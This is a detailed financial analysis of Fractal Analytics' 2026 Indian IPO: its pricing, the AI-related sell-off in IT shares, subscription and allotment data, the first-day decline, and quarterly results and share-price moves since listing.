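The February offering covered about 18% of Fractal, while Apax had sold about 6% in July, to buyers it could approach directly. Selling more shares usually means reaching less keen buyers, who tend to want a lower price. Because of the 75% quota for institutions, a price that was slightly too high could also have made the whole offering fail, so Fractal had good reason to price it cautiously. Companies with a steadier record of profits do not face that risk, so it explains a discount for Fractal in particular.

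A better version of Velamakanni's argument is also possible. The July buyers could spend weeks studying one company, and their lawyers carried out a detailed review. A fund manager choosing among many public offerings has less time for each and may avoid a business that is hard to understand. But this would apply to any complicated company, not just one that works in AI.

In the six months to September 2025, revenue and spending by existing clients both grew more slowly than in FY25, and diluted profit per share was 10% lower than a year earlier. These figures, which were not available in July, gave buyers a specific reason to pay less. But profit before exceptional items and tax almost doubled, so it is hard to say how much of the 19% discount the results justified.

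The negative operating cash flow in the same half-year, which The Daily Brief raised as a concern, was also new information. But it had changed by only about ₹29 crore from a year earlier, while a price of ₹900 instead of ₹1,110 lowered the company's value by about ₹3,600 crore. Cash flow could have made buyers more cautious, but it is unlikely to have been a main reason for the cut.

**Dependence on large clients** is a good reason to value Fractal below a company with many small clients. It does not explain the fall in valuation since July, because the top ten clients' share of revenue had barely changed.

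### The February fall in technology shares

On 30 January, the American AI company Anthropic released plug-ins for Claude Cowork, an AI agent for office work. The plug-ins automate tasks in law, sales, marketing and data analysis. Investors began selling shares in companies that do such work for others, and the selling deepened in the United States and Europe on 3 February. It hit data analytics firms in particular, which traders had once expected to be among the companies that would gain most from AI, according to LexisNexis' *Anthropic’s new AI tools deepen selloff in data analytics and software stocks*.

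Indian shares followed on Wednesday 4 February. The Nifty IT, an index of ten large Indian IT companies, fell 5.9% that day, its sharpest one-day drop since March 2020, according to *Worst week in 4 months* (Sethuraman, 2026). Kumar M and Tandon (2026) linked the fall to the Indian IT industry's reliance on large teams working on client projects.

The index lost 6.4% that week, according to Rediff's *Worst Week In 4 Months* (2026). The following week, while Fractal was taking bids, the index lost another 8.2%, its worst week since April 2025, according to Rediff's *Friday the 13th caps a week of AI-sparked horror in IT stocks* (2026). The two losses total about 14%. By 13 February, Indian IT companies had lost about $50 billion in market value that month, according to The Financial Express' *AI fears wipe out $50b from Indian IT stocks in Feb* (2026).

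AI was only one cause of the fall on 12 February. In Rediff's *What Caused Nifty IT's 6% Fall On Thu?* (2026), Vinod Nair, head of research at the brokerage Geojit Investments, attributed it partly to strong American employment figures, which made an early cut in American interest rates less likely. High interest rates tend to hurt shares with high P/E ratios most, because more of their value depends on profits many years away.

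The dates show that the sell-off did not cause the original cut. Shivalkar (2026), in *Fractal Analytics Cuts IPO Size To ₹2,800 Crore*, reported the smaller offering on 28 January, two days before Anthropic released the plug-ins. An accountant's certificate dated 3 February compares the ₹857 and ₹900 ends of the price band with earlier prices. The band became public the next day, in the middle of the Indian sell-off, according to The Free Press Journal's *Fractal Analytics Fixes ₹857-900 Price Band For ₹2,834 Crore IPO* (2026). Fractal and its banks could have seen the first falls abroad before they set the exact figures, but they had probably decided on a lower valuation by then.

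A longer period of weakness in Indian IT shares may have influenced them. The Nifty IT index fell 12.6% in 2025, according to Infinity Compliance's *Nifty IT slides to four-month low* (2026). However, almost all of its fall in early 2026 came in February, so on 3 February it was still close to where it had started the year, and no new collapse had forced a lower price.

The sell-off in IT shares helped turn Fractal's cautious price into an expensive one. The price stayed at ₹900 while the IT index fell by about 14%. To remain as attractive relative to other IT shares as it had been at the end of January, Fractal would have needed a price of about ₹775. Much of any discount Velamakanni had left for investors was therefore gone before trading opened.

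It also affected Fractal more directly than many other companies coming to market, because one of the new plug-ins was for data analysis. Vipul Bhowar of the investment adviser Waterfield Advisors told Reuters that the offering had come at an unfortunate time, when investors were worried about what such tools would do to data analytics and software businesses. Investors who feared that AI would replace Fractal's work understood that AI matters.

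### Do Indian investors misunderstand AI?

Velamakanni was right that Indian investors had few companies like Fractal to compare it with. EnterpriseAM's *Fractal Analytics drops 5% on debut, valued at INR 148.1 bn* mentions a "tepid investor response to India's AI firms", without giving examples. But investors can be unenthusiastic for reasons other than ignorance, and the same article reports that investors in the Gulf also stayed away from the offering.

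LatentView had more than twice the P/E of the Nifty 50, which is evidence against the claim that Indian investors undervalued companies because they did not understand data and AI work. The July buyers are also evidence against it, since they were largely Indian investment firms and paid ₹1,110. In early February, American and European investors, who had many more AI companies to study, were selling data analytics shares for the same reasons as Indian investors.

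American listings offer some support for Velamakanni. Entrepreneur India notes that shares in both C3.ai and the data software company Snowflake more than doubled on their first day in 2020, and a market with more technology companies may be more willing to pay for new ones. But both listed more than five years before Fractal, in a very different market, and C3.ai's share price has swung widely since. Their first-day gains may also have reflected enthusiasm rather than understanding. Snowflake earned much of its revenue from software that customers kept paying for, while Fractal mainly sold services, so investors had reason to treat the two differently.

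The complaint about complexity is more convincing. Fractal had a main business, a loss-making group of smaller ones, a stake in a medical company whose losses affected Fractal's profit, and several versions of its earnings. Investors may have understood all of this and still disliked it because it made future profit harder to predict. Clearer accounts might have removed that discount, but educating investors about AI would not have.

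Fractal could have done some of this educating in its prospectus by comparing its P/E with those of similar companies and disclosing its revenue from products, which The Daily Brief called the one thing investors cared about. Products later turned out to provide only 4% of revenue, so investors who had valued Fractal mainly as a services business in February had understood it fairly well.

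## Who bought the shares, and why did they fall on the first day?

Institutions bought about three-quarters of the shares, with Indian mutual funds the largest group. Retail investors received almost everything they bid for, so few of them still needed to buy when trading opened. Institutions had bid for far more shares than they received, but they did not buy the rest in the market at the issue price of ₹900. The shares ended 16 February 5.9% or 6.9% below that price, depending on the closing price used.

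### Who ended up with the shares?

The table combines the anchor allocation of 6 February with the allotment after public bidding. The figures are in millions of shares and come from the allotment notice Fractal Analytics published before trading began.

| Buyer | As anchors | In public bidding | Total | Share of offering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian mutual funds | 5.28 | 6.57 | 11.84 | 38% |
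| Foreign portfolio investors | 4.74 | 2.00 | 6.74 | 21% |
| Non-institutional investors | – | 4.67 | 4.67 | 15% |
| Retail investors | – | 3.11 | 3.11 | 10% |
| Insurers | 2.79 | 0.29 | 3.08 | 10% |
| Other institutions | 1.07 | 0.63 | 1.69 | 5% |
| Employees | – | 0.38 | 0.38 | 1% |
| Total | 13.87 | 17.65 | 31.52 | 100% |

Anchor investors paid about ₹1,248 crore. SBI Small Cap Fund bought shares worth ₹105 crore and the state-owned Life Insurance Corporation of India bought ₹100 crore worth, according to Outlook Money's *Fractal Analytics IPO Listing* (2026). Outlook Business' *Fractal Analytics Mobilises ₹1,248 Cr from Anchor Investors* also lists the mutual funds of ICICI Prudential, Motilal Oswal and UTI, the insurers HDFC Life and SBI Life, and foreign investors including Jupiter, Morgan Stanley Investment Funds and Goldman Sachs Bank Europe. Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs were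 also managing the offering, so their purchases are weaker evidence of independent interest than the others.

Manchanada reports in *Fractal raises Rs 1,248 Cr from anchor investors ahead of IPO* that the Kuwait Investment Authority was another anchor investor. So at least one large Gulf investor bought shares, despite EnterpriseAM's report that investors in the region had stayed away.

The 41 anchor investors applied for 14.5 million shares, only 4.5% more than the 13.87 million they received. Outlook Business described the anchor demand as robust, but banks often settle the amounts with anchors beforehand, which would make the two numbers close whatever the demand. The anchor round shows that large funds would pay ₹900 a share, but it doesn't show that many other funds were waiting to do so.

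Anchor investors could not sell on the first day, 16 February. They had to keep half their shares until 14 March and the rest until 13 May, according to Zerodha's schedule. That left about 17.7 million shares from the offering that could be sold on the first day.

### Three days of bidding

Public bidding started very slowly. The table shows the subscription multiple, the number of shares bid for divided by the number on offer. The end-of-day figures for each investor class come from Trendlyne, and those for the last morning come from Outlook Money's *Fractal Analytics IPO GMP Slides Further* (2026). The total for 9 February is an estimate from the class figures.

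| Time | Institutions | Non-institutional | Retail | Employees | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 February, close | – | 0.07 | 0.35 | 0.13 | about 0.08 |
| 10 February, close | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 11 February, 11:18 am | 0.02 | 0.34 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| 11 February, 5 pm | 4.18 | 1.06 | 1.03 | 0.61 | 2.66 |

Less than six hours before the offer closed, investors had bid for only a quarter of the shares. By 3:15 pm they had bid for 2.49 times the shares on offer, and institutions had bid for 3.98 times the shares reserved for them (Business Today, 2026). Bids for about 42 million shares, 85% of the final total, had therefore arrived in four hours.

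A late rush like this is not surprising, because institutions cannot lower or withdraw a bid once they have made it, and waiting lets them see how others are bidding and what the market is doing. But the delay meant that retail investors had to decide while the public figures showed almost no interest from institutions. Anyone who took that as a warning had only a couple of hours to reconsider after the institutions started bidding.

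### Why the published totals differ

News reports put the final subscription multiple at either 2.66 or 2.81. Both figures are based on bids for about 49.5 million shares. They differ because the number of shares on offer depended on the price.

Zerodha's copy of the exchange figures shows 18.58 million shares on offer outside the anchor portion. That is the number Fractal would have sold at ₹857, the bottom of the price band. 5paisa's *Fractal Analytics IPO Opens Slow, Subscribed 0.03x on Day 1* (2026), updated after the last day of bidding, shows 17.62 million, based on the top price of ₹900. The same bids therefore give a higher subscription multiple with 5paisa's figure.

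The final price was ₹900, so the higher figure is more accurate. The allotment notice gives 2.80 because it accounts for the employee discount, which 5paisa's count apparently does not. Kotak (2026), one of the banks that managed the offering, gives 2.77 after removing invalid applications.

| Class | Shares on offer at ₹900 | Shares bid for | Multiple at ₹900 | Multiple at ₹857 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
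| Institutions, excluding anchors | 9,246,334 | 40,526,768 | 4.38 | 4.18 |
| Non-institutional | 4,623,166 | 5,161,168 | 1.12 | 1.06 |
| Retail | 3,082,110 | 3,366,496 | 1.09 | 1.03 |
| Employees | 736,196 | 476,896 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Total | 17,687,806 | 49,531,328 | 2.80 | 2.66 |

5paisa's figure for institutions is 4.41 because it uses a slightly lower share count. Business Today's figure of 1.30 for retail investors is probably 1.03 with two digits swapped.

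Among non-institutional investors, those bidding more than ₹1 million applied for 1.24 times the shares reserved for them, while those bidding between ₹200,000 and ₹1 million applied for only 0.86 times their quota.

**Employees** showed even less interest, although they could buy at ₹815. After some applications were rejected, 2,174 employees bought 383,008 shares, about half the number Fractal had reserved for them. Many may already have had as much of their wealth in Fractal as they wanted because of their share options. At the end of the first day, the employees who bought were the only buyers in the offering whose shares were worth more than they had paid.

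### How can an oversubscribed offering fall?

The first-day price depends on how many people want to buy that day, and at what price. A high subscription multiple helps only if the investors who missed out in the offering then try to buy in the market. A popular offering leaves out a great many investors. If retail investors had bid for 20 times Fractal's retail quota, their bids for about 59 million shares would have gone unfilled.

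Fractal's retail investors asked for fewer than 10,000 shares more than they received. The table shows how many shares each class of investor asked for, after the registrar removed invalid applications, and how many it received.

| Class | Valid bids, shares | Received | Part of bid filled | Unmet demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions, excluding anchors | 40,526,768 | 9,486,208 | 23.4% | 31,040,560 |
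| Non-institutional, above ₹1 million | 3,682,480 | 3,407,556 | 92.5% | 274,924 |
| Non-institutional, smaller bids | 1,263,584 | 1,263,584 | 100% | 0 |
| Retail | 3,123,904 | 3,114,093 | 99.7% | 9,811 |
| Employees | 383,008 | 383,008 | 100% | 0 |

Retail investors had a quota of 3.08 million shares, which rose to 3.11 million after they received 31,983 shares that employees had not taken up. Their valid bids came to 3.12 million, exceeding the number available by 9,811 shares, worth about ₹8.8 million. Traders exchanged more than 700 times that many shares on the first day.

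Most retail bidders asked for a single lot of 16 shares, and all 104,586 of those with valid applications received it. In a heavily oversubscribed offering, many such bidders get nothing and have to buy in the market if they still want the shares. Fractal's single-lot bidders didn't have to, and those who had bid in the hope of a quick profit might now sell.

The small retail quota also makes the demand look stronger than it was. It was 10% of the net offer, whereas companies that list by SEBI's ordinary route must set aside at least 35%. The same retail bids would have covered less than a third of a quota that size. White & Case, the law firm that advised the banks, said the offering drew "strong interest from retail investors". There were 126,197 successful retail applicants, but their bids only just filled the quota.

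That leaves the institutions, which had bid for 31 million shares they did not receive, more than four times the number traded on the first day. If they had still wanted those shares at ₹900, they could have bought everything on sale, and the price would not have fallen below that. By Monday morning, most of that demand must have disappeared or been available only at a lower price.

The shares probably fell for several reasons. An institution that expects to receive only a quarter of its bid can ask for four times what it wants, so demand for some of the 31 million shares may not have been real. Indian IT shares also fell steeply on 12 and 13 February, when institutions could no longer withdraw their bids, so a fund manager who thought ₹900 was fair on Wednesday had good reason to offer less on Monday. Once the shares opened below ₹900 on the larger exchange, buyers had no reason to pay the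 issue price.

### What the grey market predicted

Before a listing, some investors trade the new shares informally, outside any exchange. The grey market premium is the difference between the price in these trades and the issue price. Fractal's premium fell from as much as ₹180 in early February to a discount of ₹28–30 just before trading opened. The daily quotes in the table come from IPO Watch's *Fractal Analytics IPO GMP, Grey Market Premium Today*, except the last, which is from Business Today.

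| Date | Quoted premium | What happened that day |
|---|---|---|
| 4 February | ₹165 | Price band became public; Indian IT shares fell sharply |
| 6 February | ₹99 | Anchors received shares at ₹900 |
| 7 February | ₹47 | – |
| 9 February | ₹14 | Public bidding opened |
| 11 February | ₹5 | Public bidding closed |
| 13 February | ₹0 | Shares reached buyers' accounts |
| 16 February, before trading | −₹28 to −₹30 | Listing |

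Most of the fall in the premium came before the public had bid for any shares, so weak bidding cannot have caused it. The sell-off in technology shares is a more likely cause. The falling premium may have discouraged bidding, since many small investors use it to judge whether they can make a quick profit.

These quotes are unreliable because no exchange records the trades behind them. Websites collect the prices from dealers, and readers cannot check how many shares changed hands, or whether any did. Zerodha also calls the quotes unreliable and advises investors to look at subscription figures instead.

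Fractal's grey-market quotes are an example of this problem. Outlook Money dates the premium's ₹180 peak to 3 February, the day before the price band became public, so it is unclear what price the premium was measured against. On the morning of the listing, Outlook Money reported a premium of ₹28, while Samant (2026), in *Fractal Analytics IPO Listing*, gave minus ₹28. Outlook Money probably left out a minus sign, since it said the quote pointed to a subdued listing. Negi (2026), in *Fractal Analytics Shares Slip Nearly 6% On Debut*, called the grey market flat.

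The final discount nonetheless predicted the opening price well. It implied ₹870–872, very close to the actual price on the NSE. But the quote from 4 February implied ₹1,065, and anyone who bid because of it lost money.

### Why did the two exchanges open at different prices?

Fractal's shares opened at ₹876 on the NSE and ₹900 on the BSE. Each exchange holds its own auction from 9 to 10 am on the day of a listing, according to Kotak Neo's *SEBI Proposes Changes To IPO, Re-Listed Stock Price Discovery Rules* (2026). Buyers enter the highest price they would pay, sellers enter the lowest they would accept, and the exchange looks for the price that best matches their orders. The two exchanges can arrive at different prices because they receive different orders.

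The exchanges use a common starting price only when the gap between their auction prices is large. NSE's *Member guide and FAQs on Special Pre Open Session in Capital Market* gives an example with a 5% limit, in which one auction trades 300 shares at ₹120 and the other 500 shares at ₹100. The gap is 20%, so both exchanges start from the average weighted by the number of shares, ₹107.50. Fractal's two prices were only 2.7% apart, within even the example's limit.

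The BSE's opening price may not have come from an auction match. If buyers and sellers don't agree on a price in an IPO auction, normal trading starts at the issue price, according to Outlook Business. An opening at exactly ₹900, the issue price, would fit that rule, and the BSE had few orders. Investors traded 421,000 shares there that day and 6.82 million on the NSE, according to The Week's *Fractal Analytics stock ends 7 pc lower in debut trade* (2026). The NSE's ₹876 is therefore the better measure of where the market opened. Samant's opening figure of ₹873 for the BSE conflicts with every other account.

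SEBI began a review of these auctions in May 2026 with the consultation paper *Review of price discovery mechanism through Pre-open Call Auction Session*. One complaint was that limits on the prices investors could enter distorted the result, mainly for companies returning to the exchange after a suspension. The limits are unlikely to have affected Fractal, because for an IPO they run from half the issue price to double it, which would have allowed prices from ₹450 to ₹1,800.

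### From ₹876 to the close

The shares never reached the issue price on the NSE. They rose to ₹897.30 early in the day and then fell. Upstox's *Fractal Analytics IPO Listing Highlights* (2026) recorded prices through the session:

| Time on 16 February | NSE price |
|---|---|
| 10:00 am | ₹876.00 |
| 10:15 am | ₹880.50 |
| 11:23 am | ₹861.25 |
| 1:24 pm | ₹855.00 |
| 2:32 pm | ₹860.45 |
| 3:34 pm, after the close | ₹837.70 |

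Three-quarters of the day's NSE trading took place by noon, at an average price of about ₹872. The shares then held fairly steady until the last hour, when they lost another ₹23 on much lighter trading than in the morning. That was more than a third of the day's fall from ₹900.

That late drop explains why reports give two closing prices. The last trade on the NSE was at ₹837.70, 6.9% below the issue price. The official close, which Kotak recorded, was ₹847.15, or 5.9% below. The NSE's official close is the average price over the last half-hour, weighted by trade size. Because the price was falling quickly, the average was higher than the last trade. The BSE closed at ₹847.40, so the gap between the two exchanges had almost disappeared.

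Some other published figures are wrong or need explaining. Upstox's fall of "over 4%" is measured from the ₹876 opening price, not the ₹900 offer price. TechCrunch's *Fractal Analytics' muted IPO debut signals persistent AI fears in India* put the close at ₹873.70, "down 7%". But ₹873.70 is 2.9% below the offer price, so the correct figure is almost certainly ₹837.70, with two digits swapped. The article's market value of ₹148.1 billion matches neither price, but works out to about ₹861 a share, where the shares had been trading late in the morning.

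For a retail investor with one lot of 16 shares, bought for ₹14,400, the loss at each price was:

- ₹384 at the NSE opening price of ₹876
- ₹846 at the official close of ₹847.15
- ₹997 at the last trade of ₹837.70

On the first day, investors traded about 7.2 million shares on the two exchanges, equal to 41% of the shares that buyers in the offering were free to sell. Fewer ended the day with new owners, because day traders buy and resell the same shares. Up to about 1 pm, 58% of the shares traded on the BSE were for delivery to a new owner, according to 5paisa's *Fractal Analytics IPO Makes Flat Debut then Declines* (2026). If that proportion held all day on both exchanges, roughly a quarter of the shares free for sale changed owners. Most buyers outside the anchor group seem to have kept their shares that day.

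### How unusual was the fall?

The Nifty 50 rose 0.83% on 16 February, so the wider market does not explain Fractal's first-day loss. The shares did about 7 or 8 percentage points worse than the index.

First-day losses are fairly uncommon in India but not rare. Fractal had to disclose the record of its four banks, which had handled 88 public offerings in the previous three years. About one in five (17) closed below the issue price on their first day. The count covers companies of every kind and does not show how far their shares fell. Negi noted that Fractal's subscription fell well short of the levels some recent technology listings had reached.

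Aye Finance, a lender to small businesses, took bids on the same three days as Fractal and listed on the same morning. Investors bid for only 97% of its shares, Business Today reported, and its grey market price was 2–3% below the issue price before trading began. Demand for Fractal was stronger. Aye Finance is not a technology company, so its weak demand suggests that investors that week were wary of new shares in general, not only of a business they found hard to understand.

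## Have results and the share price since listing justified the issue price?

Fractal's profits have grown fast enough since February 2026 to make the issue price of ₹900 a share look less expensive than it did at the offering. Its sales growth has been less impressive, because nearly half of the latest increase came from a weaker rupee. The share price fell to ₹733.70 in the first weeks, passed ₹1,000 by early June and was back down to about ₹806 in August. It jumped again on 4 November, after Fractal reported its first quarter with more than $100 million in revenue.

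### Four quarters of results

Fractal has published four sets of quarterly results as a listed company. The first covers October to December 2025, before the listing, but buyers in the offering had not seen these results. The figures in the table come from Fractal's calls with analysts and, for the latest quarter, from Business Standard and Makhana Mornings' *Fractal Q2 FY27 results* (2026). Growth is year on year.

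| Quarter | Revenue, ₹ crore | Growth in rupees | Growth in constant currency | Net profit, ₹ crore | Adjusted EBITDA margin | Operating cash flow, ₹ crore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2025 | 854.4 | 21% | 14% | 100.1 | 17.8% | 129 |
| January–March 2026 | 886.3 | 17% | 10% | 115.8 | 22.1% | 301 |
| April–June 2026 | 912.5 | 20% | 9% | 72.3 | 16.8% | −103 |
| July–September 2026 | 956.5 | 20% | 10% | 79.2 | – | 79 |

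Fractal (2026) announced a 71% rise in EBITDA for the September quarter. This was probably unadjusted EBITDA, because a 71% rise in adjusted EBITDA would mean a margin of about 21%, which is hard to reconcile with a net profit of only 8.3% of revenue. In the March quarter, a similar margin came with a net profit of 13.1% of revenue.

Net profit more than doubled in the September quarter, from ₹33.2 crore a year earlier. The two larger profits in the table partly reflect items that may not recur. Half of the December quarter's ₹100 crore came from a tax asset, which Fractal Analytics recorded because past losses in the United States should reduce its future tax there. In the March quarter, a British grant and an adjustment to staff bonuses added about ₹13 crore to adjusted EBITDA, raising the margin by 1.47 percentage points. Bhat, the chief financial officer, told analysts that some of this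 might not happen again.

The June quarter's results show more clearly why profit is rising. Sales, administrative and similar overheads fell from 26.2% of revenue to 24.3%, according to Fractal (2026), which explains all of the improvement in the adjusted EBITDA margin. The offering also helped, because finance costs fell and other income rose after Fractal repaid its American debt and put the unspent money in the bank. Together, these two changes account for about ₹8 crore of the ₹44 crore increase in profit before tax.

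Cash flow now looks like less of a problem than it did before the offering. Operations used ₹24 crore in the six months to September 2026, almost the same as a year earlier, but generated about ₹430 crore between October 2025 and March 2026. Fractal seems to collect most of its cash in those months of the year. Bhat attributed the outflow in the June quarter to annual staff bonuses. Over the latest four quarters, operating cash flow was ₹406 crore, more than the reported net profit of ₹367 crore.

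### How a weaker rupee lifts growth

Suppose an American client pays Fractal $1 million a quarter. When a dollar buys ₹87, Fractal records ₹8.7 crore of revenue. If the rupee weakens to ₹94.50 a dollar, Fractal records ₹9.45 crore, or 8.6% more, although the client has bought the same work at the same dollar price.

The effect on profit is larger. If the team for this client costs ₹5 crore a quarter, all of it in rupees, gross profit rises 20%, from ₹3.7 crore to ₹4.45 crore. Fractal's real gain is smaller because it also pays some staff abroad and uses currency contracts that offset part of the change.

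Fractal's revenue in the September quarter was ₹956.5 crore, up ₹158 crore from ₹798.5 crore a year earlier. Constant-currency growth was 10.3%, so revenue would have been about ₹881 crore at the old exchange rates. About ₹82 crore of the increase therefore came from selling more or charging more, and about ₹76 crore came from a weaker rupee.

Growth looks weaker still from one quarter to the next. In constant currency, revenue rose 5% in the December quarter and 1.1% in the March quarter, then fell 0.4% in the June quarter. Dollar revenue was about $97 million in both the March and June quarters. It then passed $100 million in the September quarter, which was a real improvement because a weaker rupee does not raise revenue that clients pay in dollars.

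The weaker rupee also offset pressure on Fractal's gross margin, which was 45.7% in the June quarter, slightly higher than a year earlier. Bhat said the currency had added 2.73 percentage points, while pay rises had taken away 0.75 and hiring for future growth 1.69. Without the currency effect, the margin would have been about 43%. The pay rises took effect only on 1 June, so the September quarter was the first to include their full cost. Makhana Mornings reports that gross margin fell in that quarter, which Fractal attributed partly to spending on AI engineers.

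A falling rupee does not help every part of Fractal's accounts. Currency losses were the main reason other income fell from ₹24 crore to ₹2 crore in the December quarter. But a weaker rupee usually helps Indian exporters of services overall, and Fractal's competitors benefited too. Infosys, one of India's largest IT companies, reported 10.7% growth in rupees for the September quarter, according to EconoTimes' *Infosys Cuts FY27 Constant-Currency Revenue Outlook to 1%-2% After Q2 Profit Growth* (2026). On the same day, it cut its forecast of constant-currency growth for the year from 1.5–3% to 1–2%, according to Dhruvaraj's *Infosys cuts FY27 revenue growth guidance to 1-2%, Q2 profit rises 6%* (2026).

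Fractal's 10% growth is good compared with Infosys's, but it is below the 16.7% a year that Everest Group expects for data, analytics and AI services as a whole. If that forecast is right, Fractal has been losing market share since it listed.

### Where the growth came from

Most of the growth came from healthcare. The table shows the year-on-year change in revenue from each client group, in rupees.

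| Industry | October–December 2025 | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare and life sciences | 78% | 82% | 69% | 79% |
| Banking, financial services and insurance | 26% | 42% | 36% | 30% |
| Consumer goods and retail | 14% | 11% | 19% | 11% |
| Technology, media and telecom | −2% | −19% | −22% | – |

Healthcare provided 17% of revenue in Fractal's main segment in the six months to September 2025. If its share was about the same in the July–September quarter, healthcare's 79% growth over the following year added roughly ₹105 crore to quarterly revenue, about two-thirds of the company's total increase. Exchange-rate changes accounted for part of that growth.

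One large contract does not explain this. In August, Fractal (2026) announced a deal worth more than $17 million over several years with a large American healthcare organisation. This is probably the project that Velamakanni described in July as one of the largest in the company's history. Even if spread over only three years, it would bring in less than $6 million a year, about 1.5% of Fractal's revenue. Healthcare had also been growing at a similar rate since the previous autumn, so the contract adds to an existing trend.

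Consumer goods and retail, the largest client group, is the weak point in the latest results. Its revenue grew 11% in rupees, but only about 2% in constant currency if these clients pay in roughly the same mix of currencies as the rest. Velamakanni had blamed tariffs and economic uncertainty for the group's slow growth in the December quarter.

Revenue from technology, media and telecom clients grew 6% between the June and September quarters, after a long decline. In July, Velamakanni gave analysts a new reason for the decline, saying the big technology companies were cutting other budgets because they had spent so much on AI data centres and equipment. He also took most of the blame himself and said Fractal had to execute better. The recovery began from a low base, and one of these clients' yearly spending with Fractal had dropped below $20 million.

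That client's cuts may also have made Fractal look less dependent on a few customers. The ten largest clients provided 51.8% of revenue in the June quarter, down from 55.9% a year earlier. Smaller clients were growing, which is a healthy reason for that share to fall, but a large client leaving is not.

Fractal is also trying to grow in India. On 25 August, Fractal (2026) announced a business unit to serve large Indian companies, centred on selling Fractal's own products, led by Cogentiq. India provided less than 8% of revenue before the offering, so doubling sales there would add less than 8% to the total. The unit matters more as a test of the products. Small budgets in India drove the founders to look abroad in 2005, and software may suit Indian clients better than a team of consultants. More revenue in rupees would also slightly reduce Fractal's sensitivity to exchange rates.

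Management expects larger contracts, partnerships and acquisitions to speed up growth, according to Business Standard's *Fractal Analytics bets on large AI deals, partnerships to drive growth* (2026). Five of the largest deals in the June quarter came through partners, which include OpenAI, Anthropic and the data software company Databricks. Velamakanni admitted that revenue from partnerships was still small. In November he said Fractal was discussing possible deals with 20 to 25 startups, according to EconoTimes' *Fractal Weighs AI Startup Deals to Add Talent and Industry Expertise* (2026). Acquisitions would raise reported revenue at once, so investors will need to separate acquired growth from organic growth, which accounted for all of Fractal's growth in FY26.

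### The share price since February

The shares kept falling after their first day and reached a low of ₹733.70, 18.5% below the issue price of ₹900. They first rose above the issue price in April. NiftyTrader's *Fractal Analytics Tops ₹900 IPO Price First Time Since Listing* credits the recovery to the December-quarter results, a rise in the wider market and the start of research coverage by Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley.

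| Date in 2026 | Price | Compared with ₹900 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 February, official close | ₹847.15 | −5.9% |
| 16 March, early afternoon | ₹764.35 | −15.1% |
| 23 April, afternoon | ₹963.30 | +7.0% |
| 5 June, close | ₹1,004.90 | +11.7% |
| 10 August, close | about ₹806 | about −10% |

Retail investors may have missed much of the recovery. Their stake in the company fell by 1.1 percentage points in the March quarter, according to Kotak Neo's *Fractal Analytics Ltd Climbs Past IPO Price After 8% Two-Day Rally* (2026). The price had not yet returned to ₹900, so any who had bought in the offering and sold by the end of March took a loss.

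The June price comes from Stock Analysis' *Fractal Analytics Earnings Call Transcripts* (2026). Over the next two months the shares lost about a fifth of their value. Fractal published its June-quarter results during that time. Constant-currency revenue had fallen from the previous quarter, which was a good reason to sell a share with a high P/E, and Velamakanni told analysts that the company had "underachieved".

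In August, Kotak Institutional Equities set a target of ₹1,000, 24% above the previous close, according to Moneycontrol Hindi's *Fractal Analytics Share Price* (2026). That implies a share price of about ₹806. Kotak was the fourth of the eight analysts following the company to set a target of ₹1,000 or more. In April, the targets had ranged from ₹910 to ₹1,110, the price that private buyers had paid in July 2025.

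These targets warrant some caution. According to White & Case, the offering's four lead managers included Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Kotak Mahindra Capital, which belongs to the same group as Kotak Institutional Equities. Research departments are supposed to work independently of the bankers, and the analysts may believe what they write. But a bank that has just sold shares to its clients at ₹900 would find it awkward to tell them that the shares are worth less.

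Kotak's target also implies only a modest return for buyers in the offering. If it is a one-year target, as is usual, the shares would reach ₹1,000 in August 2027. Someone who paid ₹900 in February 2026 would then have earned about 7% a year, slightly less than Fractal earns on its bank deposits.

On 4 November, the day after Fractal's board approved the September-quarter results, the shares were trading about 13% higher around midday, according to Moneycontrol Hindi. The rise shows that the results were much better than investors had feared, but not that buyers in the offering had made money. It would have taken the shares past the ₹900 issue price only if they had closed above about ₹796 the day before.

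Shares in 15 other Indian IT companies followed by BNP Paribas India had fallen about 23% in 2026 before the September-quarter results, then rose by a median of 5%, according to IANS's *IT Q2 results beat low expectations, but demand recovery pushed to FY28* (2026). The Nifty IT index lost about 14% in the two weeks before Fractal listed. If those 15 companies' shares fell by a similar amount then, they lost roughly another 10% between Fractal's listing and the autumn.

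In August, Fractal's shares were about 5% below their first-day close and 10% below the ₹900 issue price. They seem to have done slightly better than the sector since trading began, although the dates compared do not match exactly. Buyers at the issue price had done about as badly as the sector, because the offering was priced before most of the February sell-off.

### When could the early investors sell?

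The lock-in on half of the anchor investors' shares ended on Monday 16 March. This freed about 6.9 million shares for sale, nearly 4% of the company, and the price fell by as much as 4.35% that day, according to IANS's *Fractal Analytics, Aye Finance among 4 stocks that slip* (2026). The anchor investors did not have to sell, so some of the fall may have come from other shareholders who expected them to.

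The anchor investors became free to sell the other half of their shares in mid-May, just after Fractal published its results for the March quarter. This time the share price suffered no lasting damage. It was higher on 5 June than in late April, so other investors had absorbed whatever the anchors sold.

The August date involved far more shares. SEBI's rules generally bar investors who owned shares before an offering from selling their remaining shares for six months after the allotment, which for Fractal meant until about 12 August. Apax, TPG and the GLM Family Trust together still held roughly 80 million shares, more than eleven times the number that became free to sell in March, though the trust had committed to hold some of its shares for longer. Kotak published its target in the same week, after the price had fallen a long way. Fear of large sales may have contributed to that fall.

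There is no sign that Apax or TPG has made a large sale since then. At ₹806, TPG would have sold for only about 1.26 times the average cost of its shares, so it had good reason to wait. Apax's cost was ₹173 a share, so it could sell at a large profit at any of the prices in the table. Both funds will have to sell eventually, and other investors' knowledge of this may limit how far the price rises in the meantime.

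### What growth does ₹900 assume?

Fractal's net profit in the four quarters to September 2026 was ₹367 crore. The diluted profit per share for the June quarter, reported in *Outcome of Board Meeting* (2026), implies about 181 million shares once options are counted. Profit over the four quarters was therefore about ₹20.30 a share. At the issue price, that gives a P/E of 44, compared with 67 at the time of the offering.

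Without the ₹50 crore tax asset, profit was about ₹317 crore and the P/E is 51. A similar calculation for FY25, excluding one-off gains and tax savings, gave a profit of about ₹161 crore and a P/E of about 92. On this basis, profit has almost doubled in 18 months. This is the best evidence that ₹900 was a reasonable price, although the weaker rupee accounts for some of the increase.

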